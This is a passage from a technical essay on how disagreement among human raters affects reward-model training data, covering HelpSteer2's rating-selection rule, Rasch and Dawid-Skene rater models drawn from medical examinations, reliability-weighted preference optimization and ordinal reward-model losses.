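| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.078 |
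| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.041 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.011 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.012 |

### Agreement by selection

Keeping only the ratings that agree raises kappa even if no rater improves. Suppose raters ignore the responses and toss a coin, giving a 4 for heads and a 0 for tails. Kappa between them is zero. Under HelpSteer2's rule, two more people toss if the first three tosses don't match, and the team keeps three scores that do. At least three of any five tosses must match, so every response ends up with three identical scores. Kappa is now 1, even though the scores still have nothing to do with the responses.

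The rule can also change the score itself. Suppose five raters give a response 0, 0, 3, 4 and 4. Their mean is 2.2. The closest three scores are 3, 4 and 4, with a mean of 3.67, and because they differ by only one point, the response passes the last filter. The two raters who gave it a 0 disappear from the data, although they agreed with each other perfectly. The middle rater has in effect become an arbitrator without knowing it, as we can see by changing that person's score from 3 to 1:

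| Rule | 0, 0, 3, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Median of all five | 3 | 1 |
| Mean of the closest three | 3.67 | 0.33 |

When one rater changes a score by two points, the recorded score moves by more than three points, while the mean of all five scores moves by 0.4.

The last filter worked purely by selection, based only on helpfulness, and the kappas reflect this. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which correlates with helpfulness at 0.94 in this dataset. It barely changed for complexity and verbosity.

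The earlier and larger rise, from 0.465 to 0.706, is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines during the project, for example on how to rate helpfulness when the request is unclear and whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. Kappa for coherence more than doubled, which is some evidence of real improvement. The repeated reviews are too, since they could have caught careless work. But the higher values also reflect the team's decisions to keep only the three closest scores and to remove people who often disagreed. Some of those people were probably careless, while others may have had unusual but consistent tastes. To separate the effects, the team would have to publish kappa for all the ratings collected under the final guidelines, including those later removed.

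In June 2024, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 led the main RewardBench ranking with 92.0 percent. A smaller model, Llama 3 70B, scored 88.8 percent when trained on HelpSteer2, 79.1 when trained on the Open Assistant dataset and 66.1 when trained on the original HelpSteer. On a separate RewardBench category drawn from older preference datasets, the Llama model did slightly worse with HelpSteer2 than with HelpSteer, at 66.5 against 67.7 percent. The main scores show that selecting ratings didn't prevent the data from being useful. Selection may also have helped, but HelpSteer2 differed from HelpSteer in its prompts, its stronger and more varied responses and its number of raters, so the scores don't show what selection contributed. Measuring that would require training on the same responses with and without the discarded ratings.

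*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a successor dataset of 40,476 samples that also relied on selection. It reports a weighted kappa above 0.8 in every part of the dataset and attributes this to strict recruitment and quality control, but also to the removal of outlying ratings and of samples with high disagreement. The kappa does not show how much raters agreed before that removal.

### Which disagreements a ruling can settle

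An arbitrator can settle a dispute about a chatbot's answer when there is something to check, such as a date or whether the answer kept to the user's two-sentence limit. Raters can overlook a mistake of this kind, as clinicians can overlook a fracture, so a project shouldn't let a majority outvote the one person who noticed. It would be better to check every error a rater reports, which would also keep false alarms out of the data.

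Disputes about cut-points call for a general rule more than a decision on each disputed answer. If raters agree that an answer has one minor omission but can't agree whether it deserves a 2 or a 3, a senior rater can choose a boundary, as the retina specialists did. The project then has to apply that boundary to every answer, including those the raters agreed on. Otherwise the disputed answers will be graded by a different standard from the rest.

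Similarly, when a request is unclear and earlier messages don't show what the user meant, the project can adopt a convention, such as rewarding an answer that asks for clarification.

Many of the diverging preferences in the earlier agreement studies, however, come from differences over length, format and humour, where a ruling only chooses which users to please. The ruling also hides the dispute, because the reward model is then trained on a firm preference with no record that anyone disagreed. A company may need one policy on refusing borderline requests, but then it should record the label as company policy and not as the raters' preference.

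The raters' written reasons could help an arbitrator tell these cases apart, but only to a limited extent. When Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference, 90.1 percent mentioned matters close to the dataset's own criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and only 5.9 percent mentioned style. Yet Zhang and colleagues judged that format contributed to disagreement in about a third of the diverging pairs they examined in HelpSteer2. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, but the guidelines told raters to concentrate on substance, so some raters may have justified a preference based on taste by citing criteria such as helpfulness.

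The right decision for the response with scores of 0, 0, 3, 4 and 4 depends on why two raters gave it a 0. If they noticed that it cited a court case that doesn't exist, the other three should lower their scores for correctness. If they only wanted a shorter answer, the project should keep all five scores.

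## Statistical models that estimate each rater's habits

Voting, arbitration and discussion all replace or discard some of the original ratings. Statistical models can instead keep every rating, estimate how each rater uses the scale, and adjust the items' scores for those habits. This requires a record of who rated what and an assumption about why raters disagree. The many-facet Rasch model treats lasting disagreement as differences in how severely raters grade, while the Dawid-Skene model treats it as error.

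### Severity as a number

Medical examination boards use the many-facet Rasch model to study their examiners. A facet is anything that may affect a grade, such as the candidate, the task or the examiner. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, give a version with three facets:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{grade } k)}{P(\text{grade } k-1)} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty} - \text{severity} - \text{step}_k$$

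The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of grade $k$ against the grade just below it. The right side contains the candidate's ability, the task's difficulty, the examiner's severity and a step term, which is larger when grade $k$ is harder to reach from the grade below. For chatbot ratings, answer quality would replace ability, and the difficulty could be that of a rating dimension such as correctness.

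Suppose the grades are clear fail, fail, pass and clear pass, with steps of −1, 0 and 1, and a candidate of ability 0.5 attempts a task of difficulty 0. With an examiner of severity 0, the log-odds of a pass against a fail are 0.5, so the odds are 1.65 to 1. With an examiner of severity 0.66, the log-odds are −0.16 and the odds 0.85 to 1. The same calculation for the other neighbouring grades gives these chances:

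| Examiner's severity | Clear fail | Fail | Pass | Clear pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 25.8% | 42.6% | 25.8% |
| 0.66 | 16.9% | 39.2% | 33.4% | 10.5% |

The candidate's chance of at least a pass falls from 68 to 44 percent. Like the cut-point model, this model doesn't assume that the grades are evenly spaced. But its basic form gives every examiner the same steps, so severity shifts an examiner's whole scale by the same amount. It therefore can't represent an examiner who gives nearly everyone a middle grade.

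### The British physicians' examination

*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) fitted the model to 142,030 marks given by 1,259 examiners to 10,145 candidates in PACES, a clinical examination for doctors who want to train as specialists in internal medicine. Each candidate went round five stations, examining patients at some and talking with them at others. At every station, two examiners watched the same encounter and marked it on the four-grade scale without conferring. Because both saw the same performance, if one examiner kept giving lower marks than the other, the cause had to lie with the examiners.

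About 87 percent of the variance that the model attributed to candidates, examiners and stations came from candidates, 12 percent from examiners' severity and 1 percent from stations. These shares exclude random error and any tendency of an examiner to be harder on one kind of task or candidate, because the model had no term for that tendency. Severity had a standard deviation of 0.33, so the examiner in the example, with a severity of 0.66, would be stricter than all but about one in forty examiners.

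When McManus and colleagues adjusted the marks for examiner severity and station difficulty, 4.1 percent of results changed. After the adjustment, 263 candidates who had failed would have passed, and 156 who had passed would have failed. Random error was a bigger problem for borderline candidates. The pass mark was 41 out of 56, and a candidate who scored 41 could plausibly have had a true score from 35 to 47.

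Adjusting marks for severity also requires each examiner's severity to be stable over time. Among examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, severity estimates from an earlier and a later period correlated at 0.60, although the two periods shared no candidates. Among those who had seen the fewest, the correlation was 0.13, mostly because so few marks give a poor estimate of severity.

McManus and colleagues would rather not tell examiners that they are strict or lenient, because a model can correct a fixed habit more reliably than a changing one. This goes against the usual advice on rater training. A chatbot project can still train its raters and correct for their severity, provided it finishes the training before it starts to estimate severity. If it sends raters individual feedback halfway through, it should estimate severity separately for the ratings before and after.

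Examiners' severity matters far more in some tests than in PACES. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* (Faherty, Counihan and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2008 study by Harasym and colleagues of a communication skills test, in which examiners accounted for 44 percent of the variance and students for about 10 percent. The ratio of examiner to candidate variance was about 4 in that test and 1/7 in PACES, which is a safer comparison than the percentages because the two studies divided up different totals. The students may have been more alike than the PACES candidates, more than half of whom failed, and this alone would raise the ratio. Likewise, a rater's severity matters most in a preference dataset when the answers are nearly equal in quality.

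### Why PACES candidates were partly protected

Ten examiners marked each PACES candidate, so strict and lenient ones partly cancelled out. If examiners' severity has a standard deviation of 0.33, the average severity of ten independently chosen examiners has a standard deviation of 0.33/√10, or about 0.10, compared with 0.87 for the candidates' abilities. Using several stations also meant that no candidate's result depended on a single patient. McManus and colleagues suggest pairing strict examiners with lenient ones, which would balance severity more reliably than chance and let the college keep using raw marks.

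When three raters score each answer, as in most of HelpSteer2, their average severity still varies 58 percent as much as a single rater's severity does. A project that knows how severe its raters are could assign them so that no answer gets three strict ones.

Differences in examiner severity cancel out only if each candidate meets a fair mix of harsh and lenient examiners. According to *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, candidates in large examinations are usually split into groups that each see a different set of examiners, and some research casts doubt on the assumption that errors largely cancel over a whole examination. In *Re-conceptualising and accounting for examiner (cut-score) stringency*, examiners accounted for 56 percent of the variance in the pass marks for single stations, and the stations themselves for 6 percent. Combining the stations reduced the examiners' influence but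 did not remove it.

Pairing examiners also helps researchers measure severity. McManus, Elder and Dacre (2013), in *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, compared each PACES examiner with everyone who marked the same encounters. Of 1,790 examiners, 27 were clearly stricter than their partners and 34 clearly more lenient. When the team repeated the analysis with only one examiner per station, there was a serious risk of singling out the wrong examiners, because an examiner who happened to see weak candidates looked strict.

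The two examiners have to record their marks separately, because an agreed score no longer shows which examiner was stricter. Faherty and colleagues had 12 doctors score videos alone and then agree on scores in pairs, as their medical school does. The more extroverted doctors changed their scores less, perhaps because they dominated the discussion, but 12 doctors are too few to settle that.

### When adjustment adds error

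An estimate of severity contains error of its own, and subtracting it from the scores adds that error to them. Yeates and McCray measured the effect by simulating an examination at two schools whose examiners never met the same students. To link the schools, most of the examiners also scored four videos of students. The students at the stricter school were better by a matching amount, so the raw marks hid the difference between the examiners. The table shows the average error in students' scores, on a scale from 6 to 27:

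| Difference between schools' examiners | Error, raw scores | Error, adjusted scores | Students whose score became more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.59 | 49% |
| 5% of the scale | 0.71 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.59 | 75% |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.59 | 92% |

The error after adjustment is the same in every row because adjustment removes the difference between the schools, however large, and leaves a fixed amount of noise. When the schools did not differ, adjusting with fewer shared videos made the scores less accurate. With two videos and half the examiners taking part, adjusted scores contained 22 percent more error than raw ones.

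A simple rule follows. If severity has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the estimate has standard error $e$, subtracting the whole estimate replaces an error of variance $\sigma^2$ with one of variance $e^2$, which helps only if $e$ is smaller than $\sigma$. It is safer to subtract only part of the estimate, namely the fraction

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + e^2}$$

In PACES, the standard error was 0.19 for an examiner who had seen 50 candidates and 0.07 for one who had seen 400. With a $\sigma$ of 0.33, the fraction is about 0.75 for the first examiner and 0.96 for the second. A rater with only a few ratings would get almost no correction.

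### Linking raters who seldom meet

The model can compare two raters only if they have graded some of the same items or if a chain of other raters connects them. McManus and colleagues found that data from all nine sittings of PACES connected every examiner, as did data from each set of three sittings they tried. Data from only the last two sittings left the examiners in 19 separate groups. The model could then compare the strictness of examiners within a group, but not between groups.

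Shared videos can join such groups, but how well depends on which videos the examiners score. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, used a real examination in which 113 students completed 12 stations and the participating examiners each scored four videos. The team then recalculated the students' adjustments using fewer videos. The median correlation between the new and original adjustments was 0.93 with three videos, 0.85 with two and 0.52 with one.

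These correlations are inflated because the smaller sets of videos were part of the original four. When Yeates and colleagues compared adjustments based on two videos with adjustments based on the other two, the median correlation was 0.58. With a single video, correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.91, depending on the video. They cite guidance that as little as 7 percent of the data can be enough to link examiners, but note that the evidence for it is very sparse.

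HelpSteer2 appears to have too little overlap between raters to estimate their individual habits. It had about 1,000 raters and 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Each response received an average of 3.41 ratings, for a total of about 73,000, or 73 per rater. If raters did equal amounts of work and the contractor assigned prompts at random, only about one pair of raters in twelve would have shared even one prompt.

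However, a rater doesn't need to share prompts with everyone else. Each would have rated about 36 prompts, with an average of 2.4 other people on each, and so would have shared prompts with more than 80 others, which is more than enough to connect the whole pool. If severity has a standard deviation of 0.4 grades and random error has one of 0.8, a rough calculation gives a standard error of about 0.12 grades for each rater's severity. Correcting for these estimates would remove around 92 percent of the variance that severity causes.

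The next table shows what the project could learn from common answers alone, if every rater graded the same few and it used no other overlap:

| Common answers | Extra ratings needed | Standard error of severity | Severity variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.36 | 56% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 71% |
| 20 | 20,000 | 0.18 | 83% |

Adding 20 common answers to the random overlap would increase the number of ratings by 27 percent but raise the variance removed only from about 92 to 94 percent. Common answers are much more useful if the contractor splits its raters into separate teams, perhaps by country or working hours, because the chains then stop at the edge of each team. With 100 raters in each of two teams, five common answers would be enough to estimate the gap between the teams' averages with a standard error of about 0.05 grades. The main risk is that the five answers are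 unusual, as single videos were in the medical examination, so it would help to give different raters different sets of common answers.

Outsiders can't make these corrections to HelpSteer2 because its public release doesn't identify the raters. Publishing an anonymous number for each rater would take almost no effort.

### Rasch models for language model output

In 2026, researchers began to apply Rasch models to the evaluation of language models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one model to people's ratings of summaries and another to AI judges' ratings. Each model has terms for the summary's quality, the rater's severity, the rating dimension and the steps between five grades. Because severity has no natural zero and the models are separate, a severity of 0.5 for a person and 0.5 for an AI judge don't necessarily mean the same strictness.

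*Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a ten-item questionnaire about hate speech. It follows a strict Rasch tradition in which the data have to fit the model. If they don't, researchers question the items or the raters instead of adding terms to improve the fit. One check is the order of the estimated steps between categories, since a wrong order suggests that raters aren't using the categories as intended.

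*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits AI essay graders for severity and halo effects. It cites a paper by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish on correcting human labels with item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's. All this work is about evaluation. Training a reward model on severity-adjusted grades would be a further step, and it would matter mostly for single ratings such as HelpSteer's, since a rater's severity largely cancels out when they compare responses.

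### A hidden true class

Besides being severe or lenient, a rater may confuse two particular grades or overuse one of them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model for such patterns to estimate clinicians' error rates from patient records when nobody knew the correct answers. According to Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, the original data came from anaesthetists who used a standard form to grade 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. One of them graded every form three times, several weeks apart.

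The model assumes that each item has one true class, which nobody observes. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater gives each label to items of each true class. The method starts with a rough guess at the true classes, often the majority vote, and estimates the confusion matrices by counting each rater's mistakes against that guess. It then uses the matrices to work out the likely true classes, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

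The first calculation gives the probability $\gamma_{it}$ that item $i$ belongs to class $t$:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_s \pi_s \prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,\,y_{ij}}}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the share of items in class $t$, $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave, and $C^{(j)}_{t,k}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives label $k$ to an item of class $t$.

Suppose three raters decide whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable or flawed, and half of all answers are flawed. The model currently estimates that Ana is right 90 percent of the time and that Ben and Cleo are each right 60 percent of the time. Ana calls an answer flawed, and Ben and Cleo call it acceptable. The joint probability of these ratings and a flawed answer is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.072. For an acceptable answer, it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.018. The probability that the answer is flawed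 is therefore 0.072/(0.072 + 0.018), or 0.8, because Ana's rating counts for more than the other two combined.

The second calculation updates each rater's confusion matrix. Suppose Ben has labelled four answers, of which the first is the one above:

| Answer | Probability that it is flawed | Ben's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | Acceptable |
| 2 | 0.9 | Flawed |
| 3 | 0.2 | Flawed |
| 4 | 0.1 | Acceptable |

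The probabilities add up to 2.0 flawed answers. The answers Ben labelled "flawed" account for 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 of that total, so the estimate of how often Ben recognises a flawed answer drops from 0.60 to 1.1/2.0 = 0.55. Ben's vote therefore counts slightly less in the next round.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure. However, it can settle on a local optimum, and it handles sparse data badly. If a rater has seen three severe cases and labelled all three correctly, the rater's estimated accuracy on severe cases is 100 percent. Pullin and colleagues avoid such extremes by starting each rater with about eight imaginary ratings, 60 percent of them correct. Three correct ratings would then raise the estimate to (3 + 4.8)/(3 + 8), or 71 percent.

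The model also ignores the order of the grades, so renaming grades 0 to 4 after five colours wouldn't change the results. A rater who often gives a 3 to answers that deserve a 4 is probably harsh in general, but the model doesn't use that to estimate how the same rater grades answers that deserve a 3. It estimates every kind of confusion separately. With five grades, that takes 20 independent numbers per rater, compared with one severity in the Rasch model. A HelpSteer2 rater with 73 ratings would provide fewer than four ratings per number.

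Its other main assumption is that raters err independently given the true class. If three raters are each right 80 percent of the time and all call an answer acceptable, the model gives odds of 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1, that they are right. But if a fluent mistake fools all three together, their votes provide only as much evidence as one vote, and the odds are 4 to 1. The model would then assign its highest confidence to answers that fool all the raters.

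### Modelling each eye doctor

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested several ways of using individual doctors' grades to train a network that detects diabetic retinopathy. The network is obsolete, but the comparison is still informative. Each doctor had graded only some of the 126,522 training images. Two doctors grading the same image agreed 55 percent of the time, and a doctor grading the same image twice gave the same grade 71 percent of the time.

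The standard network learned to predict the average of the doctors' opinions. A second network had separate outputs for 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images each, and one more output for everyone else. It learned to predict what each doctor would say, and the team averaged the predictions. In a third version, the network also learned how much weight each doctor's prediction should get. The team tested all of them on 3,547 images with grades that three retina specialists had settled by discussion:

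| Training method | Wrong grade |
|---|---|
| Average opinion | 23.83% |
| Average opinion, labels re-estimated with a successor to Dawid-Skene | 23.74% |
| One output per doctor, equal weights | 21.86% |
| One output per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% |

Re-estimating the labels before training improved results by only 0.09 percentage points, while modelling the doctors separately and weighting them improved results by 3.25 points. One likely reason is that a single corrected label omits who disagreed and how. A network with a separate output for each doctor can learn that one doctor calls an image mild and another calls it moderate, without treating either grade as noise. Letting the weights vary from image to image brought no further improvement.

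Another experiment in the same paper suggests why raters' consistent habits are worth modeling. When Guan and colleagues randomly changed half of the training labels to wrong ones, a simple network's error rate at reading handwritten digits rose only from 1.01 to 2.29 percent. The random mistakes mostly cancelled out over 50,000 examples, but habits shared among raters would not.

HelpSteer2 has too few ratings per rater to train a network of this kind. Each doctor who was given an individual output had graded at least 1,000 images, compared with about 73 responses per HelpSteer2 rater. A project with fewer raters who each rate more responses could try it.

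### Reliability weights for preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene model to chatbot preferences. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The lesson about labels should carry over to reward models, since both kinds of training use the same comparisons.

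The method first turns every judgment into one of three votes: first answer, second answer or tie. It runs Dawid-Skene on the votes, drops the pairs that probably have a tie as their true class, and takes the likelier answer as preferred in the rest. Each rater gets a reliability score, the average chance of voting correctly across the three classes. Finally, each pair gets a training weight that depends on how far the reliable raters agree:

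$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the reliability-weighted votes, which is 0 when everyone who chose an answer chose the same one and 1 when the votes are evenly split. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the weighting is mild, because a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, less than twice the 0.50 given to an evenly split pair.

Huang and colleagues used 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, with 227 raters, and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2's collection of individual ratings. They trained two small models from 2024, using DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The table shows how often each model's answers won against those of an older GPT-4 model in an automated test that corrects for length, first with standard training and then with reliability weighting:

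| Dataset and method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3 | 49.1 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 50.8 → 52.0 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 73.1 → 80.1 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 54.6 → 55.8 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 44.3 → 46.4 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 31.0 → 38.5 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 |

Every result on the first test improved, as did 10 of the 12 results on a second test, Arena-Hard. But the largest gain came with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where standard training had gone badly wrong. Even with the new method, Qwen trained on HelpSteer2 did worse than Qwen with no preference training.

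It is also unclear whether the gains came from finding the reliable raters. On MultiPref with DPO, most of the improvement remained when the team switched off the training weights and kept only the Dawid-Skene labels. Besides correcting votes, those labels raised the share of ties from 12 to 29 percent. The team then removed the ties, so the model trained on fewer, clearer pairs. Removing the pairs that raters said they were least confident about brought a smaller gain. No comparison removed the same number of pairs based only on how close the votes were.

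The HelpSteer2 results add to this doubt. Because the dataset doesn't identify its raters, Huang and colleagues treated each of the six positions in its lists of ratings as one person, although each position mixes scores from many raters. The team notes that the positions differ systematically, with scores for the two answers further apart in the fourth and fifth. HelpSteer2 added fourth and fifth raters only when the first three disagreed, so the differences may reflect which answers those raters saw. If the method improves results without identifying individual raters, at least part of its benefit probably comes from removing close pairs.

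Reducing the scores to three votes also discards information about how strongly a rater prefers one answer. A rater who scores two answers 4 and 0 casts the same vote as one who scores them 3 and 2.

### A consistent minority looks like a bad rater

Dawid-Skene assumes one true preference for every pair. Huang and colleagues say they mean this preference as a statistical summary, not the only correct answer, but the calculation still counts every departure from it as a mistake.

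Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer detailed answers and 30 percent prefer brief ones. In 60 of every 100 pairs, one answer is plainly better and everyone prefers it. In the other 40, a detailed answer competes with a brief one. Each rater chooses the answer they prefer 95 percent of the time. The majority vote usually favours detail in those 40 pairs, so the model treats the detailed answer as correct. It then estimates that raters who prefer detail are right about 95 percent of the time and raters who prefer brevity about 59 percent of the time, because it counts the second group's choices as wrong in nearly all of the 40 pairs.

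Now suppose that one of those pairs happens to have three raters who like brevity and two who like detail, and all five vote for their own taste. A simple vote picks the brief answer. With equal shares of the two true classes, Dawid-Skene gives these odds for the detailed one:

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)^2 \times \left(\frac{0.41}{0.59}\right)^3 \approx 121$$

The model assigns a probability of more than 99 percent to the outvoted side being right. The same calculation correctly favored Ana's rating over those of two careless colleagues. It doesn't distinguish between low-scoring raters who were careless and those who had a different taste.

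The error can be more extreme when a rater always votes against the majority's preference. The model then inverts that rater's votes, so a vote for the brief answer counts as evidence that the detailed one is better.

In the real data, Huang and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.65 among MultiPref's raters, and they traced the lowest scores to people who had rated very few pairs. But Zhang and colleagues, studying the same dataset, attributed most of its disagreements to differences in taste, so a near-average score of 0.6 or 0.7 may partly reflect how typical a rater's taste is.

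The Rasch model does less damage here because it subtracts the same severity from everything a rater grades, so it can't reverse that rater's order of two answers. A rater with unusual taste fits the model poorly, which a project's staff can investigate. In PACES, the marks of 39 of the 1,259 examiners varied noticeably more than the model predicted. But the model still places every answer on a single scale of quality, and where tastes conflict, that scale is a compromise that favours the larger group.

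Clinicians can also consistently disagree with the majority. One doctor may keep reporting tiny lesions that colleagues overlook, and a model fitted only to the grades would count those reports as false positives. A closer look at the image or the patient's later course could show that the doctor was right, but there is no similar way to check a rater's preference for brief answers.

Repeated items can at least distinguish unusual taste from carelessness. In the example, a rater who strongly prefers brevity would give the same answer to a repeated pair about 90 percent of the time. A careless rater with the same score, who is right 59 percent of the time and makes errors at random, would do so only 52 percent of the time. A project should therefore show low-scoring raters some pairs again before lowering anyone's weight. If they repeat their choices, the project should check whether their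 dissent is concentrated on one feature, such as length.

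## Training experiments with reward models

After choosing which ratings to keep, a project still has to decide how they should affect training. The basic Bradley-Terry loss treats "much better" and "slightly better" the same. If the project takes a majority vote first, a three-to-two split among five raters also counts the same as unanimous agreement. Several research groups have changed the training loss to use preference strength, or changed the reward model's output to represent disagreement.

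### Three losses with hand-picked numbers

Let $d$ be the reward model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second, and suppose a rater prefers the first. The Bradley-Terry penalty is then $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three common ways to add the strength of the preference:

| Loss | Used for | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Meta's Llama 2 | $-\log\sigma(d-m)$ |
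| Scaled | HelpSteer2-Preference | $-m\log\sigma(d)$ |
| Soft label | Apple's foundation models | $-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$ |

Typical values of $m$ are 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and those of $p$ are 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. With the margin loss, the penalty becomes small only when the first answer scores well above the second, and a stronger preference requires a larger gap. The scaled loss gives one "much better" rating the weight of three "slightly better" ratings. The soft-label loss treats "slightly better" as if three out of four raters had chosen the first answer.

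The derivative of each penalty shows how hard training pushes the two scores apart. When the gap between them is already 1, the values are:

| Rating | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Better | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Much better | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

The losses differ more at larger gaps. If a rater said "slightly better" and the gap has grown to 3, the soft-label loss pulls the scores back together, because its penalty is lowest at a gap of about 1.1. The margin and scaled losses push the scores apart at any gap, though more weakly as the gap grows. Long training with either can therefore leave a large gap between answers that a rater found almost equal.

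The raters supplied none of these numbers. Developers choose them by intuition or trial and error, and have to choose again if the scale gains or loses a level.

### Learning the cut-points from the data

Afsharrad and colleagues instead apply the cut-point model to the difference between two scores, a method statisticians call ordered logit. A scale from −3 to +3 has seven levels and so needs six thresholds. The probability of level $k$ is

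$$P(k) = \sigma(u_k - d) - \sigma(l_k - d)$$

where $l_k$ and $u_k$ are the thresholds below and above that level. The lowest level has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one, so the first or last term becomes 0 or 1. The penalty is again the negative logarithm of the chosen rating's probability.

Suppose the thresholds are at plus and minus 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the first answer's score is higher by 1:

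| Rating | Level | Probability | Penalty if the rater chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second much better | −3 | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| Second better | −2 | 0.058 | 2.85 |
| Second slightly better | −1 | 0.107 | 2.24 |
| Tie | 0 | 0.195 | 1.63 |
| First slightly better | +1 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| First better | +2 | 0.258 | 1.35 |
| First much better | +3 | 0.119 | 2.13 |

A gap of 1 lies in the middle of the band for "slightly better", which runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Yet the most likely rating is "better", because its band is wider. The paper treats predicting the rating whose band contains the gap as equivalent to predicting the most likely rating, but the two methods give different answers in this example.

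Like the soft-label loss, this loss has a target gap for moderate ratings. If a rater says "slightly better", the penalty is lowest at a gap of 1, and training pulls the scores together when the gap is larger. Unlike with the soft-label loss, the model learns the bands from the data along with the scores.

Learning the scores and thresholds together creates a problem of scale. If we multiply the gap and all the thresholds in the example by ten, the gap is still in the middle of the band for "slightly better", but the probability of that rating rises from 0.245 to 0.987. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once the model places every training pair in the right band, it can always reduce the loss further by scaling up the scores and thresholds. Both kept growing in their experiments, and the team stopped this by adding a penalty on the squares of the thresholds.

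### Results on two benchmarks

The team trained three language models with seven or eight billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3. It then tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another set of pairs in which one answer counts as correct. The "symmetric" version of ordered logit uses the same distances for preferences in either direction, while the "asymmetric" version learns all six thresholds separately. The table gives each loss's average over the six combinations of model and dataset:

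| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% |

The symmetric version has the best averages, but at least one of the older losses beat it in five of the twelve individual comparisons. Two of its seven wins were by 0.3 points or less, and each result comes from a single training run.

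The asymmetric version gives a rough idea of how much such runs can vary. It can represent everything the symmetric version can and learns only three extra numbers, yet it scored more than three points lower on both benchmarks. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. An unlucky run or less stable training could also explain the gap, and repeated runs would help distinguish these explanations.

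### Fewer errors, and smaller ones?

The difference looks larger when the comparison is with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer2, errors on RewardBench fell from 433 with Bradley-Terry to 282 with the ordered-logit model. The mean error margin, or how far the wrong answer's score exceeded the right one's, fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordered-logit model's remaining errors are mostly narrow ones on ambiguous cases.

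The margins don't support that conclusion, because they are raw score differences and the two models use different scales. The penalty on large thresholds also keeps the ordered-logit scores small, and the Bradley-Terry model had no such penalty. Dividing every Bradley-Terry score by 7.6 would reduce the mean error margin to 0.50 and the largest from about 20 to 2.6, without changing any rankings. The ordered-logit model's largest error margin is about 2.5, so the mean and the maximum shrank by nearly the same factor, as they would if only the units had changed.

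A fairer test would convert each gap into the predicted share of raters who prefer the higher-scored answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3.83 predicts that 98 percent of raters would prefer the wrong answer, which is overconfident. The equivalent figure for the other model depends on its learned thresholds.

The number of errors does not depend on the scale, so the fall from 433 to 282 is better evidence. But 282 errors in RewardBench's 2,985 tasks would mean an accuracy of 90.6 percent. In the paper's main results, the same method averages 84.3 percent across four categories and exceeds 90 percent in only one. Different weighting of the categories could explain part of that gap.

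### Predicting the rating itself

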